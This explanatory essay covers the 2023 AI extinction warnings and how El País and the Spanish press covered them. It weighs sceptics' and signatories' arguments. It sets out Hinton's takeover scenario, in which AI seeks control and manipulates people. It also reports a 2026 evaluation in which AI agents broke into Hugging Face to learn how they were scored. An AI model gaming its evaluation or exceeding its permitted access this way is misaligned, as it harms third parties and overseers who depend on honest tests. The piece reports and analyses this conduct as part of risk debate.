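# Javier Salas and El País on the AI catastrophe warnings of 2023

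## The three warnings of March to May 2023

Between late March and the end of May 2023, many of the scientists and executives who had built modern artificial intelligence warned in public that it could end in catastrophe. The signatories of an open letter first asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. Then Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the underlying technology, left Google and began giving interviews about its dangers. Four weeks later, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three warnings concerned existential risk, meaning a risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, although the open letter also covered jobs and propaganda.

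The Madrid daily El País was among the newspapers that covered these events. Javier Salas, its deputy editor for science, health and technology, has worked there since 2014 and specialises in science, technology and the environment, according to CASW Showcase's professional biography, *Javier Salas*. In 2021 he and Mariano Zafra became the first Spanish journalists to win an AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award, for an article on how the coronavirus spreads through the air.

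### The pause letter

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a newer model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Microsoft built versions of the technology into its Bing search engine, and Google had a rival called Bard. These products run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models could also write computer code and draft legal documents, and this range of abilities made many people fear for their jobs.

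The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press a week later. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the important developers. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

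Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols intended to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for the harm their systems caused and fund more safety research.

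Work on existing systems could continue. Two days after the news broke, the institute repeated this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), explaining that it did not seek to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. In the FAQs, the institute wrote of models "larger" than GPT-4. Size is easier to measure than power, but it is not quite the same thing.

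The signatories complained mainly about speed. They described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even the makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked rhetorically whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. They argued that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". In their support, they cited a recent statement by OpenAI that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind them grows. The signatories said that point had arrived. To show that a halt was possible, they listed technologies that society had already held back from pursuing, including human cloning.

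The letter's footnotes cite two quite different bodies of work. One includes a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. The other includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Bostrom's writing also helped shape longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. The two bodies of work are hard to reconcile, and Bender rejected the letter as soon as it came out.

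More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn reported its launch on 29 March. The best known were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company most affected, in 2015. He was its biggest early donor, left its board in 2018 and had recently criticised its turn towards profit. The letter's scientific credibility came largely from Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec institute Mila and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023) records that he signed on 29 March. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, also signed.

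The list then grew quickly. Brown reported more than 27,000 signatures in May in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* put the number above 30,000 at the end of that month. The institute's page now shows 31,810, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first ten weeks.

No laboratory paused. On the day of the launch, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, while a spokesperson for Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, called it "helpful" that people were beginning to debate approaches to safety. In May, OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, but that was its own timetable and did not bind its rivals. Governments imposed no moratorium either. Senator Cory Booker told a hearing on 16 May that there was no body to enforce a pause and that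 "nobody's pausing", CBS News reported in *Father of ChatGPT*. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That appeal has drawn over 134,000 signatures.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, said he had left Google. Hinton had worked for half a century on neural networks, which are computer systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. For decades most of the field thought the approach was hopeless. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used it to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their company, Hinton joined Google in 2013, and Sutskever later became chief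 scientist of OpenAI. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

Some readers took the interview to mean that Hinton had resigned to attack Google. He denied this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left to discuss the risks of the technology "without considering how this impacts Google" and that "Google has acted very responsibly", as reported in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He also gave his age as part of the reason. According to Time, Google had offered him a policy role, which he declined because he had never been much good at policy or interested in it. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public before he left.

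A change of mind about the brain led Hinton to resign. He had always assumed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like it would improve them. In February 2023 he had what he called a "slow eureka moment" and concluded that digital intelligence might already be the better kind, though on a smaller scale.

Hinton explained his reasoning most clearly in the abstract of a lecture he gave that November, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023). Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. This uses a lot of energy and requires very precise manufacturing, but it lets exactly the same model run on any number of machines. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each connection counts. A thousand machines can start with identical weights and each read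 a different collection of text. Each machine works out how the weights should change based on its text, and then all of them apply the average change, so every copy learns something from what the other 999 have read.

People have no such method. Hinton compares the brain to analog hardware, in which knowledge depends on the quirks of one physical device and is lost when that device fails. The knowledge can be passed on only by having a younger device imitate the older one's outputs, which for people means teaching. Two days after the *Times* interview, he told a conference that if he learned a lot of quantum mechanics and wanted someone else to know it too, getting that person to understand would be "a long, painful process". He thinks sharing between copies is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person, even though, as he told the conference, such models have far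 fewer connections than a brain. Hinton says digital machines also have the advantage of backpropagation, a procedure that traces an error back through the network and corrects each weight according to its share in the error, and nobody has found a procedure for analog hardware that scales as well.

Hinton's claim about sharing is hard to dispute, because averaging changes across many copies is a normal way to train large models. It is less certain that learning more makes a system more intelligent. Hinton himself hedged, saying that digital computation is "probably" far better at acquiring knowledge and "may" soon be much more intelligent than people.

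The new view brought Hinton's forecast forward. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but now he told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that they might be only five years away. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in Fortune (2023). The five-year figure made headlines, but it looks like the near end of a wide range. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalled that a year earlier he had guessed there was an even chance of AI smarter than people within five to twenty years, and he moved the range to between four and nineteen. He also said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner.

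As Brown reports it, Hinton's argument that a machine cleverer than people could also be dangerous depends on subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system sets itself on the way to a task. AI systems have no built-in wish for food, shelter or survival. But Hinton expected that someone would sooner or later give them the ability to create their own subgoals, and that a capable system would soon find that "getting more control" helps with almost everything else. Having read every novel and all of Machiavelli, it could manipulate people into acting for it, without needing robots or weapons. At worst, he said, humanity might prove to be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He offered this only as a possibility, and in the November abstract he identified the open problem as how to ensure that such systems never want to take control.

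He also had less extreme worries. In the same interviews, he spoke about fake images and text so convincing that people would no longer know what was true, about lost jobs, and about "bad actors" who would use the technology to sway elections or build robot soldiers.

Hinton had much less to offer on remedies, as he admitted. He thought scientists should not enlarge these systems further until they knew whether they could control them, which is close to what the pause letter's signatories wanted. Yet he did not believe a halt would happen, because Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China, the technology brought real benefits in medicine, and nobody could detect secret work on AI the way inspectors can detect work on nuclear weapons. According to Mammoth Times, he told El País within days of leaving Google that the pause letter was "completely naive". He drew what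 little hope he had from the fact that a takeover would be bad for every country, which gave rivals a reason to cooperate.

### The extinction statement

On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to require licences and tests for AI models before their release, as DW reported in *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Two weeks later he signed a much shorter statement.

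The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It reads in part that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the center said that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them took those risks seriously. The statement proposed no law, halt or deadline.

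More than 350 people had signed by the first day, according to Goudarzi (2023). They included the heads of the three companies then at the front of the field: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The scientists included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or in person. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

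Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, and the differences between the two texts largely explain why. Signing the letter would have meant calling on their own companies to stop work on their next models, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. It would also have meant agreeing that those companies were in an out-of-control race, under leaders who had no right to decide such things. The statement contains neither the demand nor the accusation, and it was kept short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. Both a supporter of a moratorium and an executive who wanted licences and tests while development continued could accept every word. A signature therefore reveals very little about what the signer wanted anyone to do.

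Commercial interest probably mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Mostaque signed both texts while running an AI company, Stability AI, though it was best known for generating images and a pause on models beyond GPT-4 may have threatened it less. Hinton had no employer to protect when he signed the statement. He shared the fear behind the pause letter but did not think anyone would stop.

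## What Salas and El País published about the warnings

No signed article or recorded statement by Javier Salas about the three warnings has been found, so his view of them is unknown. His CASW Showcase biography covers his jobs and prizes and doesn't mention AI. He may still have written or spoken about the warnings, and a deputy editor can influence coverage without signing it.

In January 2024 El País published a piece whose headline translates as "Artificial intelligence: fear is not an argument". Its author was Javier Sampedro, not Javier Salas, according to a footnote by Álvarez Cantalapiedra (2024) in *Luces sombras y riesgos de la inteligencia artificial*.

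### The coverage in May 2023

On 3 May, just as Hinton's departure was making news, El País published a criticism of the pause letter, *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on its opinion pages. According to a column of reading notes in a Spanish paediatrics journal, *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2023), the writer was N. Oliver, who has a doctorate in AI from the MIT Media Lab. Oliver warned readers against "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and wanted regulation to deal with the social harm that AI companies were causing. Oliver wrote as a contributor, so the piece did not necessarily reflect the newspaper's position.

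El País followed with *What if artificial intelligence isn't the apocalypse?* on 19 May, three days after Altman's Senate hearing. The version in circulation has no byline, so its author is unconfirmed. In the subheading, the newspaper attributed AI's sudden prominence to "a mix of fear and trendiness" and suggested that the technology might be overhyped.

The writer began with signs of the excitement about AI. Google searches for it had multiplied by five in six months, and Altman was already testifying to Congress, which Mark Zuckerberg had taken 14 years to do with Facebook. The writer then introduced "criti-hype", a word from 2021 for criticism that adds to the hype about a technology by accepting its promoters' claims. The writer also complained of "heavy and bombastic phrases" about AI and called Hinton's departure from Google the pinnacle of them. The article quotes Hinton only from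 an interview he had given El País that month, in which he said that people probably learn less efficiently than computers. That remark is an odd example of bombast because it is hedged and technical. The writer also left out the reasoning behind it, which was about copies of a model pooling what they learn.

The writer asked four people for comment: the technology analyst Benedict Evans, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging app Signal, the Cambridge researcher José Hernández-Orallo and Matt Beane, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. None of them defends the warnings. Altman, Hinton and the British government's outgoing chief scientific adviser appear only as examples of the mood the writer wanted to question.

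Surprisingly little of the article is about the apocalypse, too. Most of it concerns jobs, chatbots' mistakes and whether society will change more slowly than people expect. These are reasonable subjects, but they do not settle the question in the headline, since a technology could disappoint employers for years and still become dangerous later. Beane and Whittaker explain the fear that machines will take control mainly as a habit of the human mind. Hernández-Orallo comes closest to addressing the substance of that fear when he objects that nobody has defined how capable such a system would need to be, or at what.

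The wording also becomes more confident as the article goes on. At first, the writer presents a limited impact as a possibility that deserves more attention. Near the end, the writer refers to "the long-term realization of AI's limited impact", as if it were an established fact.

El País (2023) covered the extinction statement in a very different tone, in a news story published the same day, 30 May. The Brazilian site that republished the story in Portuguese credits only the newspaper. The story's opening is somewhat stronger than the statement. The statement called for making it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction, but El País reported the "conclusions" of 350 executives, researchers and engineers that AI poses such a risk, which makes a shared judgement sound like the result of an investigation.

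The rest of the story is background from people who were worried: Altman's Senate testimony, a long extract from the pause letter, and Hinton. It includes no sceptics. It repeats Hinton's remark about the brain and computers, which had served as an example of hype on 19 May, but here El País introduces him as someone raising the alarm.

The story gives Hinton's forecast that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years, so he was already using that wide range in May 2023 and did not add it in retrospect. El País was less careful in reporting that he had left Google because he believed AI could end civilisation within years. The story's quotes from him do not go that far. They are about when machines might become cleverer than people, and whether anyone can guarantee that their goals will benefit us.

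### The article of 3 June

The fullest treatment came four days later, in *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing so many…* (Pérez Colomé, 2023). The attribution to Jordi Pérez Colomé comes from Upcarta, a site where people recommend articles, not from El País's own byline. On that evidence, the article should be credited to him rather than to Salas.

Pérez Colomé organised the article around five questions:

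1. What needs to be regulated?
2. Why so many manifestos?
3. Is all of this a smokescreen?
4. Does the old story about the end of the world really apply?
5. But what if the hype is all true?

Early on, he tells readers to expect several explanations for the alarm, "some more sincere, others more cynical". The cynical ones mostly come first.

The section on regulation is mainly about Yann LeCun and has very little about what to regulate. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the statement, and he thought it was too early to discuss making superhuman AI safe. Pérez Colomé adds that Altman admitted OpenAI still lacked some of the ideas it would need to build a superintelligence. Readers therefore see these reasons for calm before any signatory has explained the danger.

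In the section on the manifestos, Pérez Colomé notes that the company heads did not sign the pause letter and infers that they did not want to stop their research. He also reports that on 19 May the Future of Life Institute emailed signatories of its letter and asked them to "join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei", because it was essential to "normalize and legitimize" debate on the most serious risks. The email was evidently recruiting for the extinction statement, so Amodei had apparently agreed to sign at least 11 days before publication. Organisers of open letters routinely collect names this way, so the email does not count against the signatories' sincerity, but it suggests that the "sudden concern" Pérez Colomé describes was partly the result of planning.

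He then turns to the smokescreen argument, which claims that talk of future catastrophe serves AI companies by drawing lawmakers' attention away from harms AI systems were already causing in 2023, such as false answers, bias, privacy breaches and copyright violations. He presents this only as "one possible explanation" and relies for much of it on Jake Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University. Pérez Colomé is less cautious about OpenAI, writing that Altman and two colleagues had asked everyone to stop worrying about current models. In the passage he quotes, they play down the risks of current systems by comparing their level to that of other internet technologies, but they acknowledge that the risks exist and don't tell anyone to stop worrying.

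The section on the end of the world presents the views of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote one of the papers cited in the pause letter, and Émile Torres, who studies theories of human annihilation. Both attack the ideology of the people behind the warnings, and no signatory replies to them at this point. Pérez Colomé introduces the critics as opponents of "these exaggerated manifestos". "Exaggerated" is his own word, so he sides with them on that point before he quotes either of them.

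The last section considers whether the signatories meant what they signed. El País asked ten academics why they had signed, and Pérez Colomé sorted their answers into four groups. He names eight of the ten.

| Reason for signing | Academics named |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Andrew Briggs (nanomaterials, Oxford); Juan Pavón (software engineering and AI, Complutense University of Madrid) |
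| Nobody fully understands how these systems work | Alessandro Saffiotti (computer science, Örebro); Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan (law, Cambridge) |
| Uncertainty calls for caution | Edoardo Gallo (economics, Cambridge); Bojan Arbutina (astrophysics, Belgrade) |
| Other problems are no reason to ignore this one | Helena Matute (psychology, Deusto); Michael Osborne (AI, Oxford) |

Five of the eight work outside computing, which makes it harder to explain their signatures by commercial interest. But an astrophysicist's or a lawyer's concern is not strong evidence that the danger is real. Pérez Colomé does not explain how the paper chose the ten, so their answers show some of the reasons people signed, but not how common each reason was.

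He also leaves unclear which text they had signed. He introduces them by mentioning thousands of researchers who believe "research should be paused", which can only refer to the pause letter. This is too broad even for the letter. He similarly writes in his opening that its signatories called for a six-month halt to AI research, a reading the Future of Life Institute had rejected in its FAQs two months earlier.

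The article's headline is sceptical of the warnings. It refers to "doomsday manifestos", a phrase few signatories would choose, and to the people who had pushed for AI. That description fits Altman and Hinton but not a professor of psychology in Bilbao. The opening has the same weary tone, adding AI to the world's existing "wide variety of apocalyptic visions". The heading of the last section calls the warnings hype but allows that they might be true. A headline writer or the translator for the English edition may be responsible for some of this wording.

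The article divides its space much more evenly. The section on sincere belief is the longest of the five and takes up over a third of the text, about as much as the smokescreen and end-of-the-world sections together. The critics had their sections to themselves, but the signatories share this one with Browning, who returns halfway through to deny that anything called AI poses an existential threat.

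The article's order helps both sides, since readers who stop halfway will have met little except doubt and suspicion, while those who finish will end on Osborne, who answers the smokescreen argument directly and gets no rejoinder. On Twitter, Osborne called the article "nuanced and comprehensive" and remarked that "for some reason, I get the last word". Getting the last word was an obvious reason to be pleased, but a signatory who felt that El País had ridiculed his position would hardly have recommended the piece.

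Pérez Colomé seems to lean towards the sceptics, mainly on the companies' motives. He is more sympathetic to the fear itself and gives his own argument for taking it seriously, asking whether anyone would pull the trigger if a 100-round magazine held three bullets. The number three is only an illustration. Gallo, whom he quotes next, thought the risk of extinction from AI within a century "very low" but was fairly sure it was not zero.

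### Two studies of the Spanish press

An opinion column, two features and a news story are not enough to characterise a newspaper's coverage. Two groups of researchers have analysed much larger samples of the Spanish press, both of which included El País.

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, collected 912 articles containing the abbreviation "IA" (*inteligencia artificial*) from 12 newspapers, six traditional and six born online. The articles appeared between 23 April and 23 May 2023. That period includes Hinton's departure and Altman's Senate hearing, but it starts more than three weeks after the pause letter reached the press and ends a week before the extinction statement, so the study does not cover the first reaction to either text.

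The researchers analyzed the articles using software with an automatic coding feature from OpenAI, which attached topic codes to more than 9,400 quotations. They kept those with a code related to ethics, checked them by hand and ended up with 344 quotations on 14 topics. The most common topics were the risk that AI will destroy humanity and the need for ethical standards, at 11.5% each. Malicious use followed at 10.1%, and potential benefits accounted for 5.6%. In the quotations about humanity's destruction, speakers compared AI with nuclear weapons and dwelt on the rivalry between the United States and China.

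González-Arias and López-García conclude that a pessimistic view of technology dominated the debate. They also found that the big technology companies were its leading voices, while politicians, governments and civil society took a limited part. The finding about pessimism needs some caution because only about 40 quotations, just over one in ten, concerned the destruction of humanity. Selecting passages about ethics also tends to bring in worries and leave out routine product news. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have captured the whole ethical debate.

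El País supplied 36 of the articles and 15 of the quotations, and 15 quotations are a poor basis for describing the newspaper. The researchers report no systematic differences between the newspapers, only some between the traditional titles and the online ones.

The second study covers all three warnings. García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* in a Complutense University journal in 2026. They collected 2,705 texts containing "IA" that six newspapers had published from December 2022 to November 2023. They searched these for the word *riesgo* (risk), discarded uses unrelated to AI, and kept 547 statements that indicated who or what was at risk.

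Risks to civilisation and humanity were the most common, with 152 statements (27.7%), followed by risks to individuals (26.5%) and to the economy (17.9%). Only five statements concerned the environment. The civilisation and humanity category includes severe damage to civilisation as well as extinction.

Searching for the word *riesgo* ("risk") probably helped that category rank first. The extinction statement contains the phrase "risk of extinction", so any newspaper that quoted it in Spanish would normally have used *riesgo*. A reporter can describe a copyright dispute or a chatbot's invented facts without using the word, and the search would miss the passage. The published counts also contain an error. For the online newspaper El Confidencial, they show 111 passages with the word "risk" but 282 in which the word refers to AI, even though the second group is part of the first.

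García-Orosa and colleagues found that the media, regulators and companies spoke most about the risks, and that civil society had too small a part. They suspect that some company representatives promoted long-term existential risks out of self-interest, drawing attention away from immediate ones and hindering regulation. This is essentially the smokescreen argument. Their counts can show which groups talked about which risks, but the motive is an interpretation, which they present as a possibility. They also found people who minimised the risks and tried to discredit those giving the warnings.

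Of the texts they studied, El País published 15 in March 2023, 23 in April and 38 in May, the month of Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The count fell to 26 in June and 12 in July, but reached its highest level of the year, 46, in November. Over the whole year, El País had 255 texts and 76 of the classified risk statements. That is about 30 statements for every 100 texts, against 20 across the six newspapers, and only the small online paper Infolibre had a higher rate. Longer articles could account for some of the difference. The table of risk types combines all six newspapers, so it does not show how many of El País's 76 statements were about the survival of humanity and how many were about jobs or privacy.

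## The sceptics' arguments and the signatories' replies

Most of the sceptics El País quoted on the extinction statement appear in the June 2023 article credited to Pérez Colomé. García-Orosa and colleagues also list it under his name and date the Spanish original to 2 June. No article by Salas on the warnings has turned up, so there are no sceptics from his reporting to add. Some of the sceptics Pérez Colomé quotes thought the danger remote or unreal, while others cared more about who was warning of it and why.

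### Dog-level AI and superintelligence

Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on Twitter on 30 May 2023 that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought that until someone had a basic design for "even dog-level AI", discussing how to make it safe was premature. In the Spanish text of his article, Pérez Colomé himself adds that this "existential hyperbole" credits AI with a capacity nobody yet knows it has. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada whom García-Orosa and colleagues quote from the Spanish press, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

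The first half of LeCun's argument is weak, because governments prepare for the next pandemic even though the virus behind it may not exist yet either. His point about design is more serious. Engineers make aircraft safe by studying how particular aircraft fail, and rules for a machine nobody can describe may not fit any machine that people build.

Bojan Arbutina, the Belgrade astrophysicist who signed the statement, conceded to Pérez Colomé that the threat might be exaggerated, but said that if it was not, "we won't have time to reconsider it". He assumed, without defending the assumption, that the first serious failure would be too fast or too large to recover from. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand who signed the pause letter, put the same worry more carefully in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). He said that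 developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there is a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

Jake Browning, a philosopher at New York University, told Pérez Colomé that people who think language is the core of intelligence will naturally see a talking machine as one step from a superhuman one. He thinks they are wrong about language. He also said, "I don't think superintelligence makes sense as a concept", and that nothing labelled AI poses an existential threat. Pérez Colomé describes him as comfortable "denying all risks", which is unfair, because Browning lists many present risks in the same article.

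Browning's reasons do not support so broad a conclusion. He may well be right that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have a vast amount of. But a system could be dangerous without beating people at everything. It might be enough to beat them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

The same article includes a test that Sam Altman proposed in 2023. He said a system that could not add to scientific knowledge or discover "new fundamental science" could not be a superintelligence. Three years later, AI systems were adding to knowledge rapidly. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The same month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory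 of what computers can efficiently approximate. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These proofs count against the idea that AI models can only talk fluently about what people already know. They also make it hard to defend LeCun's view that large language models were heading for a technological dead end, which he still held in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They do not show that superintelligence has arrived, because Altman named something a superintelligence must be able to do, and a system can meet one requirement without meeting the rest. It is also debatable whether a theorem is "fundamental science" in the sense he meant.

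The proofs are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. Hinton's argument depends on a system that is more capable than people, sets its own intermediate aims, would benefit from control in pursuing them, and cannot be stopped by people. A mathematical proof is evidence only about the first condition, and only in a field with unusually clear rules. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. Anyone trying to take power from people would have no such checker and would face opponents who adapt.

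An incident in July 2026 bears more directly on the other steps. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. That looks a lot like the intermediate aims Hinton described. But the attack was far from a takeover, and the agents' hacking is less surprising because the evaluation was a test of hacking.

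The break-in also makes LeCun's word "premature" hard to defend. A robot may still be worse than a dog at crossing a cluttered room, but the agents got past the limits people had set for them without a dog's abilities, and investigators had a real system and failure to study.

Two months later, Cristian Canton, a former head of AI at Meta who now leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, was still firmly sceptical. In *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, an interview by del Castillo (2026), he said that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Misuse is a risk, and Hinton had worried about it too. Canton may be right about the scale of the danger, but misuse does not explain what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents were seeking information about their own evaluation rather than carrying out a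 criminal's plan.

### Three bullets in a 100-round magazine

Pérez Colomé drew a comparison with three bullets in a 100-round magazine, presumably meaning a 3% chance of disaster, as with three loaded chambers out of 100 equally likely ones. The comparison does not work literally, because a magazine feeds its rounds in order and the first pull of the trigger would fire.

About eight billion people are alive. A 3% chance that all of them die equals 240 million expected deaths (0.03 × 8 billion). This figure excludes future generations, so a person can take the risk seriously without accepting longtermism.

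The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. If every new generation of AI carried a separate 3% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving ten generations would be about 74% (0.97¹⁰), and after 23 generations disaster would be more likely than not. But if 3% is the total risk over a century, spread evenly, the risk is only about 0.03% a year.

Pérez Colomé adds that we would want the bullets out even if we did not know whether the gun existed. That is sensible, but if there is a one in ten chance that the gun exists, the overall risk falls to 0.3% and the expected deaths to 24 million.

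Edoardo Gallo, the Cambridge economist, told El País that "we have very little idea of the probabilities". He described the probability as "very low" but not zero, which the Cambridge Faculty of Economics also reports on its website, but he gave no figure to replace the 3%. His description fits both a probability of one in a thousand, which means eight million expected deaths, and one in a million, which means eight thousand. A policy that is prudent in the first case could be absurd in the second.

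Some signatories did commit to a threshold of risk. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. We cannot tell from Gallo's answer whether the risk is that high.

The gun comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. Nobody gains anything by pulling the trigger, but people build AI for its benefits, including the medical ones that Hinton acknowledged, and giving it up would mean losing them. The comparison is therefore a better argument for spending money and effort on reducing the risk, which is roughly what the extinction statement asked for, than for stopping AI development.

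### The smokescreen argument

Proponents of the smokescreen argument have quite good evidence that laws about present harms would cost AI companies money. They have mixed evidence that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from those laws, and little evidence that company heads talk about extinction in order to distract them.

OpenAI itself supplied much of the sceptics' material. Shortly before the extinction statement, Altman and two colleagues published "Governance of Superintelligence", in which they played down the risks of current systems. They wrote that the systems that concerned them would have "power beyond any technology yet created". Around the same time in London, Altman said OpenAI would consider withdrawing ChatGPT from Europe if the European Union over-regulated it. One option before the European Parliament would have forced companies to reveal the copyrighted material in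 their training data. Days later he tweeted that OpenAI was no longer thinking of leaving, and Pérez Colomé cites reports that it was looking for a European headquarters.

OpenAI therefore wanted rules for future systems while resisting some of the rules for the product it was selling. This is consistent with a smokescreen, but it is also what one would expect from executives who sincerely thought those systems would be far more dangerous and, like most executives, disliked paying for regulation.

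Browning thought the warnings also helped Altman because lawmakers who regarded AI models as incomprehensible would need company experts to help write the rules. Pérez Colomé notes that Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, publicised her meetings with Altman and Amodei just after announcing a voluntary code of conduct. Browning believed the EU was a threat to the companies because it ignored the hype and treated their models as services. It could then ask ordinary questions, such as whether the information was reliable and whether the companies respected privacy and copyright.

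Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest case for the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, points out that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. AI executives, by contrast, advertise a future catastrophe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that within months von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology.

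That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings changed her mind. Legislators later delayed some of the AI Act's protections against present harms and added another. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned apps that create fake nude images, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

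Kayser-Bril also treats the pause letter as part of the same strategy, but the letter fits poorly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Musk did, but the newspaper 20 Minutos, in an article that García-Orosa and colleagues quote, suggested he wanted to buy time for his own new AI company. That would be a selfish reason to slow down rivals, but it has little to do with distracting regulators.

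The press figures give the argument only limited support. In the six newspapers García-Orosa and colleagues studied, statements about risks to civilisation and humanity rose from 25 in April 2023 to 31 in May, while those about risks to individuals fell from 24 to 17. Companies also spoke about AI risks more than any other group in May. But the two kinds of risk received almost equal attention over the whole year, so coverage of catastrophe did not displace coverage of present harms.

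Michael Osborne, the Oxford professor of AI, told El País that his purpose in raising existential threats was "the exact opposite of trying to rule out short-term harm". He wanted to show that governments were doing too little to control a technology in the hands of a few opaque and powerful companies. Helena Matute, the psychologist in Bilbao, wanted global agreements covering all the risks. She said that limiting the discussion to risks some people already found obvious was "avoiding the problem". Both replies answer the suspicion that signatories in general wanted to protect the industry. They do not show that Altman was sincere, since his motives could have differed from Osborne's and Matute's.

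Even proof of a cynical motive for the warnings would not settle whether the danger is real. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, but burglars still exist. A motive does affect how much weight a person's word deserves. If Altman would have warned of extinction whether or not he believed in it, his warning is no evidence either way, and the evidence has to come from people who gain nothing by warning and from how the systems behave.

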